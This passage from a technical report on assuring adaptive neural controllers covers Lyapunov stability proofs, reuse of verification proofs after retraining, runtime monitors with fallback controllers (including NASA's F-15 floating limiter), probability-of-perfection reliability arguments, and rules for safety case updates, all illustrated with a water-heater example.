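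Ugare and colleagues derived the formula to show when an old proof can be reused, but did not test it as a limit on learning. In the 2000s, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, who also worked on the aero-engine proposal described earlier, had suggested limiting learning. Their network's behaviour could be written as fuzzy rules, such as "if the flow is low, the power is low", and safety constraints from the hazard analysis limited how far learning could change those rules.

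### Proving that the learning settles down

A developer can analyse the learning rule and the equipment as one system instead of limiting the weights directly. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the system's state that is never negative and does not rise as the system runs. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl behaves this way. Friction keeps reducing the energy, so the marble cannot climb higher than where it started and eventually comes to rest at the bottom.

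A simplified heater with one learned number shows how the calculation works. Let e be how far the outflow is above the setpoint in °C, d an unknown heating effect that the designers left out, and w the correction that the heater learns. The learning rate γ sets how fast w changes:

- rate of change of e = −2e + d − w
- rate of change of w = γ × e

A suitable Lyapunov function is V = e² + (d − w)² ÷ γ. Its rate of change is:

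2e × (−2e + d − w) − 2(d − w) × e = −4e²

The terms containing d cancel, so V never rises, whatever the value of d. The heater can learn the right correction even if d is unknown.

A stable heater can still scald somebody. Suppose the setpoint is 85 °C, γ is 1, w starts at 0 and d is 24 °C per second. The outflow eventually settles at 85 °C, as the theory predicts, but it first rises to 93.8 °C and stays above 90 °C for 2.2 seconds, which is the hazard. To rule this out, the developer has to show that V starts at 25 or less. Since V cannot rise, e then never exceeds 5 and the outflow never exceeds 90 °C. With γ at 1, this means the correction may be wrong by at most 5 °C per second when the heater starts.

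Faster learning limits the temperature rise but makes the heater less tolerant of sensor delay. With γ at 100, the same disturbance raises the outflow to only about 87 °C, but the temperature then swings above and below the setpoint about 1.6 times a second before it settles. If the learning rule receives the temperature more than 0.02 seconds late, the swings grow instead of dying out, because the correction keeps increasing after the water has cooled. With γ at 1, the heater tolerates a delay of about 2.7 seconds. A sensor delay of 0.6 seconds would therefore be acceptable with slow learning but dangerous with fast learning.

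Aircraft face the same trade-off. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a controller whose gains are too high repeatedly over-corrects, so its commands oscillate wildly. Yet a learning system that flies an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful. Jacklin and colleagues know of no general method that guarantees learning within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft. The 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane is a standard warning that adaptive control can excite motions its designers left out of their model.

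### Tiwari's proof for a damaged aircraft

In 2010, Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, applied this kind of proof to a neural flight controller, using a model supplied by NASA's Jacklin. The controller works as follows:

1. A reference model turns the pilot's command into desired rates of roll, pitch and yaw.
2. A conventional controller calculates a correction from the error (the gap between the desired and actual rates) and from the error accumulated over time.
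3. A neural network adds a correction meant to cancel the effect of damage to the aircraft.
4. A model of the undamaged aircraft converts the result into commands for the ailerons, elevator and rudder.
5. The network keeps changing its weights in response to the error and the accumulated error.

Let m be the mismatch between the network's correction and the actual effect of the damage. On each axis:

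rate of change of error = −Kp × error − Ki × (accumulated error) + m

Tiwari's method, bounded verification, limits the search for a proof to Lyapunov functions of a chosen form. Here the form is V = error² + b × (accumulated error)². A program called QEPCAD then looks for a value of b, and for limits on the error and the mismatch, that make the proof work for every state of the system. Tiwari reports three results:

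- If the mismatch never exceeds 1, the error always returns to 1 or less, whatever the damage and the network's initial weights.
- Without any limit on the mismatch, the squared error always returns, at least in the limit, to no more than 0.05 times the squared mismatch.
- If the damage and the signals that the weights multiply stay constant, the errors and the weights settle down.

Two of the paper's printed numbers need correcting. V is certain to fall only if b equals Ki, but the paper gives b as 10, and Ki is 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw. If b equals Ki on each axis, the first result holds for all three. The factor of 0.05 in the second result is right for roll, but the same calculation gives about 0.08 for pitch and 0.125 for yaw.

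The first result assumes much of what the network is supposed to achieve. It shows that if the network learns to cancel the effect of the damage closely, the mismatch is small and the error returns to a small value, but it does not show that the network will learn this. The third result does cover the learning rule, but it assumes constant signals, which Tiwari calls a strong assumption. The signals depend on the aircraft's motion and the pilot's commands, so they change throughout a manoeuvre.

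A guarantee that the error always returns to 1 or less is also weaker than a guarantee that it never exceeds 1. The error could exceed 1 during every manoeuvre, and the first two results set no limit on how large it becomes before it returns. A safety case for the aircraft would need such a limit, as the heater's does.

Tiwari also examined controllers that use an algorithm called recursive least squares to learn a model of the damaged aircraft. Suppose the algorithm has to find a and b from observations of a × x1 + b × x2, and this sum is always zero. Setting both a and b to zero fits every observation, so the algorithm never finds the true values. In Tiwari's example, adding 0.1% random variation to the data helped, but the estimate was still 10% wrong after 10,000 steps. The NASA model came close to this worst case. Multiplying the data by a large constant made the learning faster.

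When a controller works well, its commands vary little, which can leave the learning algorithm with too little information. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances or switch the learning off temporarily, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very hard to verify.

### Reusing an old proof after retraining

After a developer retrains the network, a new proof from scratch gives the strongest result, but it may take hours. If the weights have changed only slightly, much of the old proof may still apply.

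In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) store the range of values that each layer of the original network can produce. After the weights change, they check whether each layer still maps its stored input range into its stored output range. If every layer passes and the last one produces only safe outputs, the whole network is safe. Each check involves only one or a few layers, so the checks can run in parallel.

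In the small network, the old proof might have stored the bound h1 + h2 ≤ 1. If retraining changes only the output weights, to 1.2 and 0.9, the verifier needs to check only the last layer. The output y is then at most 1.2, so the rule still holds.

Cheng and Yan tested proof reuse on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. They fine-tuned its network four times, and each new proof took between 4% and 38% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. They also enlarged the range of inputs without changing the weights, and the new proofs took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original time. They kept the weights of the convolutional layers, which process the image, fixed and verified only the layers after them. If a change pushes the first layer outside its stored range, there may be nothing to reuse.

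IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses the way the old proof divided the problem. It stores the tree of cases the verifier examined, such as "neuron 1 on, neuron 4 off". For the new network, it removes the splits that helped little and starts from the remaining cases. It still checks every case with the new weights, so a poor choice of cases can slow verification but cannot produce a false proof.

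The tests of IVAN mainly used networks whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits, which a manufacturer might do to fit a network onto a small chip. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting the proof again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. In the best case, it cut the time from 76 seconds to less than 2. Proofs that were already quick became slightly slower.

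They also changed every weight at random by up to a fixed percentage. The table gives IVAN's speed relative to a fresh proof, so a figure below 1 means that reuse was slower:

| Image classifier | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 512 neurons | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, 9,508 neurons | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, 4,852 neurons | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, 6,244 neurons | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
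| Photographs, 6,756 neurons | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Reuse always helped at 2%, but at 10% it slowed down the proofs for four of the five networks. The benefit can end abruptly. On two other versions of the photograph classifiers, IVAN was faster than a fresh proof with 3% of the weights set to zero, but about 8 to 14 times slower with 7%. A developer can protect against this slowdown by starting a fresh proof at the same time and using whichever finishes first.

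Newer tools first check the cases that the old network passed most narrowly. This finds a fault sooner if the new network has one, but saves little time otherwise, because the tools must then check every case.

### Shortcuts that need unchanged weights

Some recent methods reuse results only between questions about the same network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of neurons that the verifier has ruled out and skip them in later questions. They prove this is valid if the new question covers a subset of the old inputs and forbidden outputs. The method made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The heater's developer could use it to move from a proof about all inflows to one about inflows colder than 2 °C.

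The same shortcut would be unsafe after retraining. In the original network, h1 and h2 can never both be above zero, so a verifier could rule out that combination. If the first-layer weights vary between 0.9 and 1.1, h1 and h2 can both be above zero when x1 and x2 are both 1, so a verifier that still ruled out the combination would skip a case that can occur.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that reusing proofs does not always save time, even on one fixed network. The existing method stores a region of values inside the network that the verifier has already shown to be safe, and skips the remaining layers when the values for a new question fall within that region. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast or slowed it by up to 14%, depending largely on how the network was trained. Their tool, FastCert, first tries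 200 sample questions and uses stored regions only where they are likely to save time. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

### Matching the proof to the adaptation

| Approach | What one proof covers | Adaptation it suits | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weights | Every permitted set of weights | Type I, or Type II if the rule holds only under some conditions | A formula for last-layer changes (Ugare and colleagues), not tried on a learning system |
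| Stability proof | Every state that the learning can reach in the model | Type I or II, if it also rules out the hazard | Three axes of a model aircraft, analysed separately (Tiwari) |
| Proof reuse | One new network | Type III, and retrained releases | An image classifier with 9,508 neurons (Ugare and colleagues) |

The sizes in the last column are not directly comparable. The image classifier has far more neurons, but its proofs concern small changes to single images and involve no physical system. Tiwari's model includes the aircraft's response over time, which is much harder to analyse. Tiwari wrote in 2010 that even five-variable models were sometimes too large for automated tools.

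For the heater, limits on a few output weights are probably the most practical choice. The developer can finish the proof before deployment, and an assessor can read the limits. A stability proof would give more information about how the water temperature changes over time, but it needs a trustworthy model of the tank. Proof reuse gives the network the most freedom to change, but the heater would need enough computing power to run a verifier.

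### Verifying a network while it learns

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, designed a way to reuse proofs for networks that keep learning in operation. At every step, the method must show that the current network obeys the safety rule before the system uses the network's output.

A full check at every step would be too slow, so the method first measures how far the weights have moved since the last one. If the movement is within the margin allowed by the old proof, the old result still holds. In the small network, with a margin of 0.5 and learning steps of 0.01, at least 50 steps could pass before the next full check. Because the method measures from the last full check and not from the previous step, small changes cannot add up unnoticed. When the movement exceeds the margin, the method keeps the old division into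 cases and recalculates only the layers that changed.

Wei and Liu report speed-ups of up to 100 times across their methods for changing inputs and changing weights. Ugare and colleagues describe the networks as relatively small and the weight changes as limited to the last layer. The method is also incomplete, so it may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

Tiwari's proof and Wei and Liu's work show that researchers can prove useful properties of networks whose weights change during operation. Neither work proved that a physical system would avoid a hazard while its network learned. Tiwari's results concern a mathematical model of an aircraft, and Wei and Liu check the network's outputs but don't analyse what the equipment does with them.

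Wei and Liu also do not say how to repair the network when a check fails. Their method stops the process so that somebody can repair it. In the meantime, the heater could return to its last verified weights.

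## Runtime monitors, limits and fallback controllers

A heater still has to control its water after its network fails a check, so the developer can add a monitor and a simpler fallback controller. The learned controller normally runs the heater, and the monitor switches to the fallback when the heater comes too close to a hazard. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes as "using simplicity to control complexity".

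The developer verifies the monitor and the fallback, and the learned controller can then change without a new proof. Learning under such protection would count as a Type 0 adaptation, but only if the developer can support four claims:

- The monitor detects the danger.
- The fallback takes effect in time.
- No single cause disables both the learned controller and its protection.
- The fallback can recover from any state in which it takes over.

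### Supporting the four claims

Detection is easy for the heater because a thermometer measures the hazard directly. In most systems, the developer has to choose what to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case rather than the software requirements, because critical software often meets its requirements while the system around it fails.

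Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, despite having plenty of fuel on board. Two computers managed the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, with the "healthier" one in control. That computer calculated the right commands but could not transmit them to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The same wrong assessment of the computers' health therefore disabled both the pumping and the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed, which could have raised an alarm much earlier.

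The timing claim depends on what the fallback does. The cut-off described earlier closes the outlet valve, so the hot water stops as soon as the valve shuts. A fallback that only cuts the power has to allow for the hot water still flowing out. If it acts when the outflow reaches a trip temperature T, and the water heats by at most r degrees per second, the condition is:

sensing + decision + switching + recovery − (90 − T) ÷ r ≤ 2 seconds

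Recovery is the time from cutting the power until the outflow is back below 90 °C. The subtracted term is the time from when the monitor acts until the water reaches 90 °C.

If the sensor delay is 0.6 seconds, the electronics and the relay add 0.1 seconds each, and recovery takes 3 seconds, the total is 3.8 seconds, so a trip at the 90 °C limit would be far too late. A trip at 88 °C is early enough if the water heats by at most 1 °C per second, because the outflow then spends only 1.8 seconds above the limit. But if a second tap halves the flow and the water heats by 2 °C per second, it goes from 88 °C to the limit in 1 second, and the outflow stays too hot for 2.8 seconds. The trip temperature would have to fall to 86.4 °C. With a setpoint of 85 °C, an ordinary overshoot of 1.5 °C would then trigger the fallback.

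Besides timing, the claim about recovery requires the developer to identify the states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and to make the monitor trigger the fallback while the system is still in one of them.

### Why a monitor that may be perfect is special

Developers can multiply the failure rates of a controller and its monitor only if the failures are independent, and experiments with separately developed programs have shown that developers cannot assume this. Some demands are hard for every design. If a controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and its monitor misses one danger in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one failure in a million. But suppose 1% of demands on the heater follow the opening of a second tap, and the controller and monitor each fail on 10% of these and on no others. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if their failures are unrelated within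 that 1%, both fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times the multiplied rate.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by making a different kind of claim about the second channel. They base their approach on the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, in which either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that its design has no faults is at least conceivable.

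They call a channel perfect if it never has a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that channel B is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
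3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. If pA is already known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing more about whether A will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails, given pA and pB) ≤ pA × pB

The fourth step is the conditional-independence result. If a channel fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor has a 0.999 probability of perfection, the bound on the system's failure rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one failure in a million demands.

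Rushby explains that a 0.999 probability of perfection means that only one of 1,000 similarly engineered systems would be expected ever to fail. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore an average over possible designs. The pair never fails with 999 of the monitors, but may fail once in 1,000 demands with the other. A manufacturer that puts one monitor design into 100,000 heaters does not get this average, because either all the heaters have the flaw or none does.

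The result also covers only design faults, not hardware failures such as a broken valve or relay. The heater's cut-off must have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.002. If its monitoring software has a 0.001 chance of being imperfect, that leaves 0.001 for the hardware. The hardware described earlier would meet that limit if a technician tested it every six months instead of every year.

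### Doubts about the probabilities

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If channel A fails a test because the developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor has reason to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's estimates, assuming no such fault. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. That value raises the bound in the example from one failure in a million to 11 in a million, nearly all of it from C. Cutting the monitor's probability of imperfection tenfold, to 0.0001, would lower the bound only to about 10 in a million.

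Littlewood and Rushby also describe a method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that does not assume independent beliefs. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's PFD is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining 15% doubt makes this much weaker than a claim that the PFD is 10⁻⁸.

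The probability of perfection is the hardest number to justify. Evidence for it would be a very simple design, a machine-checked proof and tests without a failure. A single critical failure in the final tests disproves the claim, and the developer must then replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, and cite the good record of highly assured aircraft software, but concede that nobody has experience assessing such numbers. Direct measurement is impractical because, by the formula used earlier for failure-free tests, showing a 0.999 probability of perfection with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 similarly engineered monitors, all of them faultless.

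In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose PFD is small enough to be equivalent to perfection in practice. This may be easier to defend, but it doesn't help with a learned monitor. A short program that compares a temperature with 90 °C could be perfect, but a neural network that detects pedestrians will miss some of them. The network's developer therefore has to measure how often it fails and account for failures it shares with the controller.

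### When the protection causes the danger

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any reading that high as implausible and interpreted it as a data bus failure. It automatically reset the bus, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery.

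The monitor worked as specified, but the roll rate was real and the rule was a poor indicator of a failed bus. Proving that the software followed the rule would not have helped the pilots. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the rule's accuracy as a separate matter, which the developer has to measure because it varies from one situation to another.

False alarms also follow different mathematics from missed dangers. For a monitor that watches a continuously operating controller, Littlewood and Rushby give these bounds:

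- rate of missed dangers ≤ M1 + (controller's failure rate) × (probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting danger)
- rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + (false-alarm rate of an imperfect monitor) × (probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect)

M1 and M2 cover faults in shared parts, such as a common sensor. A reliable controller reduces the first rate but does not affect the second, which depends only on the monitor. If a false alarm would be serious, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability that the monitor is imperfect may have to be as low as one in a million. That requirement can be relaxed to about one in 1,000 if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise a false alarm.

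False alarms matter most when the monitor switches adaptive behaviour on. Rushby discusses controllers that take over only when an aircraft is damaged or outside the range of its normal controls. A regulator might accept an uncertain controller in an aircraft that would otherwise crash. But a false alarm would put that controller in command of a healthy aircraft, so Rushby expects regulators to be extremely concerned about the switch. Less confidence is needed that the heater's monitor will avoid false alarms, because they usually just leave somebody without a hot shower.

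Rushby proposes monitoring the safety case's assumptions and switching only when one is false. Flight 903 suggests a limit to this idea. "The aircraft does not roll faster than 40 degrees per second" is a reasonable assumption about normal flight, yet it was false that day although nothing was wrong with the bus. A false assumption shows that something is unusual, but the developer must still show that the chosen response suits every way the assumption can fail.

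### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA tested an adaptive controller with a pilot on board in its F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System project. The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of its wings. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft respond to the stick like a reference model with good handling. Neural networks for pitch, roll and yaw corrected the controller's commands whenever the aircraft's response differed from the model's.

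*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes simple networks that each computed a weighted sum of six to ten inputs. The learning rule updated the weights 80 times a second. Engineers capped the size of the weights and set a dead zone for each error signal so that the networks did not learn from small errors. To size the dead zones, they flew fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulation of the undamaged aircraft and made each zone 20% larger than the errors they saw.

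The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, while the conventional controller ran on four redundant channels. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) say they worried most about a "hardover", in which a faulty network abruptly commands a large movement of a control surface and holds it. The pilots required that switching off the networks never jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. Structural loads also had to stay within 80% of the design limit.

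The first monitor returned the aircraft to conventional control when a measurement such as acceleration or roll rate crossed a fixed limit. This fallback worked in two tests, but the monitor triggered it too late in one and not at all in the other. In simulation, Larson and colleagues inserted a pitch-up hardover and the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll test, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did not trip, although the response was unacceptable.

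The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which acts on the network's command before the aircraft responds. It surrounds the command with a window that can move only slowly. Inside the window, the command can change at full speed. If it keeps moving in one direction, it soon reaches the edge, and the limiter then slows it, stops the learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge after 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over. In the same pitch test, the limiter held the response to about 2.3 g.

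The engineers checked the limiter by simulating each test manoeuvre repeatedly, starting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case with a canard fault, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it.

### The flight results

The team simulated failures in flight by changing the control software. In one set of tests, they froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick then produced only half the expected pitching force and also made the aircraft roll. With the networks on, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

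In another set, they altered the canards' response so that the aircraft became less stable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how much stability remained without the networks:

| Canard setting (normal is 1) | How far the loop's gain could fall before instability | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 47.3° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 41.3° |
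| −1.50 | 18% | 17.4° |
| −1.75 | 7% | 12.4° |

The networks improved the stability margins and brought the response closer to the reference model. But the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so the margins measured on one manoeuvre might not hold for the next. At the time of Bosworth's paper, the team had flown the networks only as far as the −1.50 setting.

The limiter had a drawback too. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that it switched the networks off 14 times, but not how many of these trips were necessary. In some simulations it switched them off almost as soon as they engaged, typically with the largest simulated failures, when the pilot would most want the networks' help.

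### Limits as airworthiness evidence

The limiter is an early example of a safety filter, which restricts a learned controller's commands instead of immediately replacing the controller. It was central to the argument that the F-15 was safe to fly. Larson and colleagues mention a stability proof for the learning, but Burken and Larson say the project's attempt to use such methods for verification was "not conclusive". The engineers instead assumed that the networks could issue any command at any time, and showed that the limiter would contain the effects.

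An assessor can follow this argument without understanding the networks' weights, and the argument stays valid after the networks learn something new. Littlewood and Rushby describe similar reasoning in aircraft development guidelines, which allow a function that needs the highest assurance level, A, to combine a main channel built to Level C with a monitor built to Level A.

However, the evidence supports claims only about what the filter limits. The floating limiter protected the airframe and the pilot from sudden, sustained commands. It deliberately allowed rapid changes that soon reversed, so it was poorly suited to stopping an oscillation like the one in roll. The developer of a passenger aircraft would need separate evidence about how the aircraft handles while the networks are learning, and about whether it can fly safely without them after the limiter disengages them. The F-15's failures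 were simulated, so the team could cancel them, but after real damage the conventional controller might not be a safe fallback.

### A student with a verified teacher

Cao and colleagues use a fallback that also trains the learned controller. Their "student" is a neural network that has learned by trial and error in a simulator and continues to learn on the real machine. Their "teacher" is a controller calculated from a physical model. A coordinator reduces the machine's state to one number, which is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the safe region:

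V = sᵀPs

Here s is a list of measurements such as position and speed, and P is a matrix that weights them. When V reaches a threshold below 1, the teacher takes over for a fixed number of control steps. During that time, the teacher's actions replace the student's in the training data, so the student learns what it should have done. The teacher runs continuously in the background because a delay in calculating its first command could cause a loss of control.

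Cao and colleagues prove that the teacher reduces a measure of the distance to its own target by at least a fixed factor at every step. If that factor were 0.8, the measure would fall to a tenth of its starting value within 11 steps. The proof assumes that the error in the physical model varies only within a known bound. A broken leg or an icy floor could violate that bound, and the guarantee would then no longer apply, although Cao and colleagues describe the system as learning to tolerate "unknown unknowns".

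The condition that keeps the teacher inside the safe region also leaves a gap at handover, because it uses the threshold value of V and the actual value may be higher. If one bad action by the student took V from just below a threshold of 0.65 to 0.95, the teacher would start with much less room than the condition assumes. A developer would have to limit how far the student can move the machine in one step, just as the F-15's engineers had to limit what the network could command.

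The experiments used a simulated cart balancing a pole and a real four-legged robot. For the cart, the researchers set the friction outside the range used in training. The original network and a version that kept learning without a teacher both left the safe region, while the version with a teacher stayed inside it after two, three, four and five rounds of further learning.

The robot's network was trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second, and the real robot was then commanded to walk at 0.35. With the teacher on, the robot stayed within its limits for height, speed and direction in every 15-second run shown, including the first. By the twentieth run, when the teacher was switched off, the student network had learned to walk safely by itself.

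These results show that the switching works on real hardware, but they are weak evidence of reliability. Twenty runs are too few to rule out frequent failures, as with the delivery drone's flights in calm air, and the student was changing throughout the runs. A safety case would have to rely on the proof and on evidence that the physical model is as accurate as the proof assumes.

### Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs

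The monitors described so far react to danger in the machine's motion or commands. Others are meant to detect inputs unlike those in the training data, so that the system can act before the learned component makes a mistake. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues built an early version for the F-15's networks. It estimates the uncertainty in the network's output and shows it as a band around that output. In a simulator, the band was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply when a canard failed, and narrowed again as the network adapted.

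That pattern makes it hard to decide what the monitor should do. If it switched the network off whenever the band was wide, it would do so just after a failure, before the network had time to compensate. A narrow band does not prove that the output is correct either, because a network can converge to a wrong output with high confidence.

How unfamiliar an input looks is not a reliable guide to how dangerous it is. When somebody opens a second tap, the heater's flow and temperature readings may each stay well within their usual ranges. Only the sudden change is new, so a detector that examines one reading at a time would miss it. Conversely, replacing a sensor with a slightly different type might make every reading look unfamiliar even though the network handles them all correctly.

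False alarms are a problem even for an apparently good detector. Suppose one heating cycle in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary cycles. In a million cycles it catches 95 unfamiliar ones, misses 5 and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. At ten cycles a day, each heater has a false alarm about every ten days. If every alarm shut the heater down, its owner would soon look for a way to disconnect the detector, but the owner might not notice an alarm that only selected the factory gains for one cycle.

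If a car's monitor checked ten camera images a second and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise hundreds of false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding would remove many of these, but it would also delay the response to real problems. Some false alarms would still get through, because consecutive images are so similar that false alarms tend to come in runs.

The 95% in the heater example is also the hardest kind of figure to trust. Testers can measure it only on unfamiliar inputs that somebody thought to collect, but the detector is mainly meant to catch inputs that nobody foresaw. If the detector learned from the same data as the controller, both may have the same gaps. A developer can use such a detector to reduce risk, but should not multiply its miss rate by the controller's failure rate as though the two were independent.

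Online learning complicates detection further because the network keeps learning from new data. A fixed detector will raise alarms about conditions that the network has since learned to handle, but one that adapts with the network may fail to flag a slow drift towards danger. For the heater, the developer can let the detector adapt and leave the 90 °C limit fixed.

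## Planning for updates before the first deployment

The heater's network and its detector for unfamiliar inputs may both change after the sale, while the 90 °C limit stays fixed. An assessor who approves the heater also approves how it will change, so the developer has to set the rules for these changes in the first safety case. For each kind of change, the rules must state what may change, which data it may use, which checks it must pass, who approves it and how to undo it. Some regulators can formally approve such a plan, as the next section describes.

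For the heater, the plan might look like this:

| Decision | Heater switches gains by itself | Manufacturer releases a retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Option 1 or option 9, as stored at the factory | New weights in a network with the same layers, inputs and outputs |
| Data | Inflow readings less than 1 second old | Logged heating cycles from the operational domain, none of them from the test set |
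| Checks | The conditions for the option hold | A new proof, the full tests and a comparison with a fixed reference version |
| Approval | The developer, before the first sale | A named safety engineer, for each release |
| Way back | Option 1 within 1 second | The previous release, stored in the heater |

The safety case needs a separate argument for rolling back to an earlier release. Suppose technicians fit a more powerful heating element, and the manufacturer retrains the network to suit it. If the new network behaves incorrectly, restoring the previous release could be worse, because that network was trained for the weaker element. The plan therefore has to list the conditions under which each stored version is still acceptable, and what the heater does if none is.

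In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) describe the rules for replacing network weights that they built into a US Navy prototype. They hope the prototype will eventually track activity on ships' decks. Each of its networks has an active set of weights that keeps learning and a reserved set that does not. The active set replaces the reserved one only if a supervisor approves, the new weights meet the safety and performance standards, and the old weights either fail those standards or perform worse. However, one setting turns off the need for human approval, so a safety case that relies on the supervisor must also ensure that approval stays required.

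The prototype cannot measure its accuracy on live images, because nobody labels them, so it uses confidence scores instead. Goodman and colleagues tested it only on pictures of rotated digits. Retraining helped when the rotation changed slowly but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. A plan that relies on retraining should therefore set a limit on how fast the surroundings may change.

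### Tracing the damage through an argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, treat a change as damage to the argument, which engineers trace and then repair:

1. Recognise that something challenges the safety case.
2. Mark the item it challenges in the GSN tree.
3. Follow the links to find the claims that may have lost support.
4. Choose a repair, and check whether it damages anything else.
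5. Rebuild the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down.

The first step, noticing that something has changed, can be the hardest. Train drivers who hear a warning buzzer too often may learn to cancel it without thinking. If they do, the safety case's assumption that drivers respond to the buzzer no longer holds, even though nobody has altered the train.

Kelly and McDermid work through an example from a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In simplified form, the argument is:

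- Goal A: The system responds in less than 5 seconds.
  - Goal B: Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds.
    - Solution: The timing analysis results, which assume that the processor's instruction times are correct.
  - Goal C: The slowest response measured in tests is 2.4 seconds.

After the regulator has accepted the argument, engineers discover a flaw in the timing analysis tool. The results are invalid, so Goal B loses its support, and Goal A may lose some too. Goal C still supports Goal A with plenty of margin, but tests can miss the slowest path through a program. The engineers could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair or replace the analysis with something else. Kelly and McDermid consider it most effective to correct the tool and rerun the analysis, keeping the assumption about instruction times. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, the engineers restate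 Goal B and link it to the new results, but they don't need to change Goal A.

The gap between 2.7 and 5 seconds was what Kelly and McDermid call a "crumple zone". They recommend building such margins into an argument from the start, along with different kinds of evidence for the same claim.

A change of context spreads further, because it challenges the goal the context belongs to and everything beneath that goal. If the manufacturer starts selling the heater in places with colder water, every test and proof for the old range comes into question. Software can mark all the items that might be affected, but an engineer has to decide which are, and should record the reason for any "no impact" decision. The argument tree also omits some dependencies. For example, a revised failure modes analysis may change the numbers in a fault tree even though no line connects them.

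### What survives retraining

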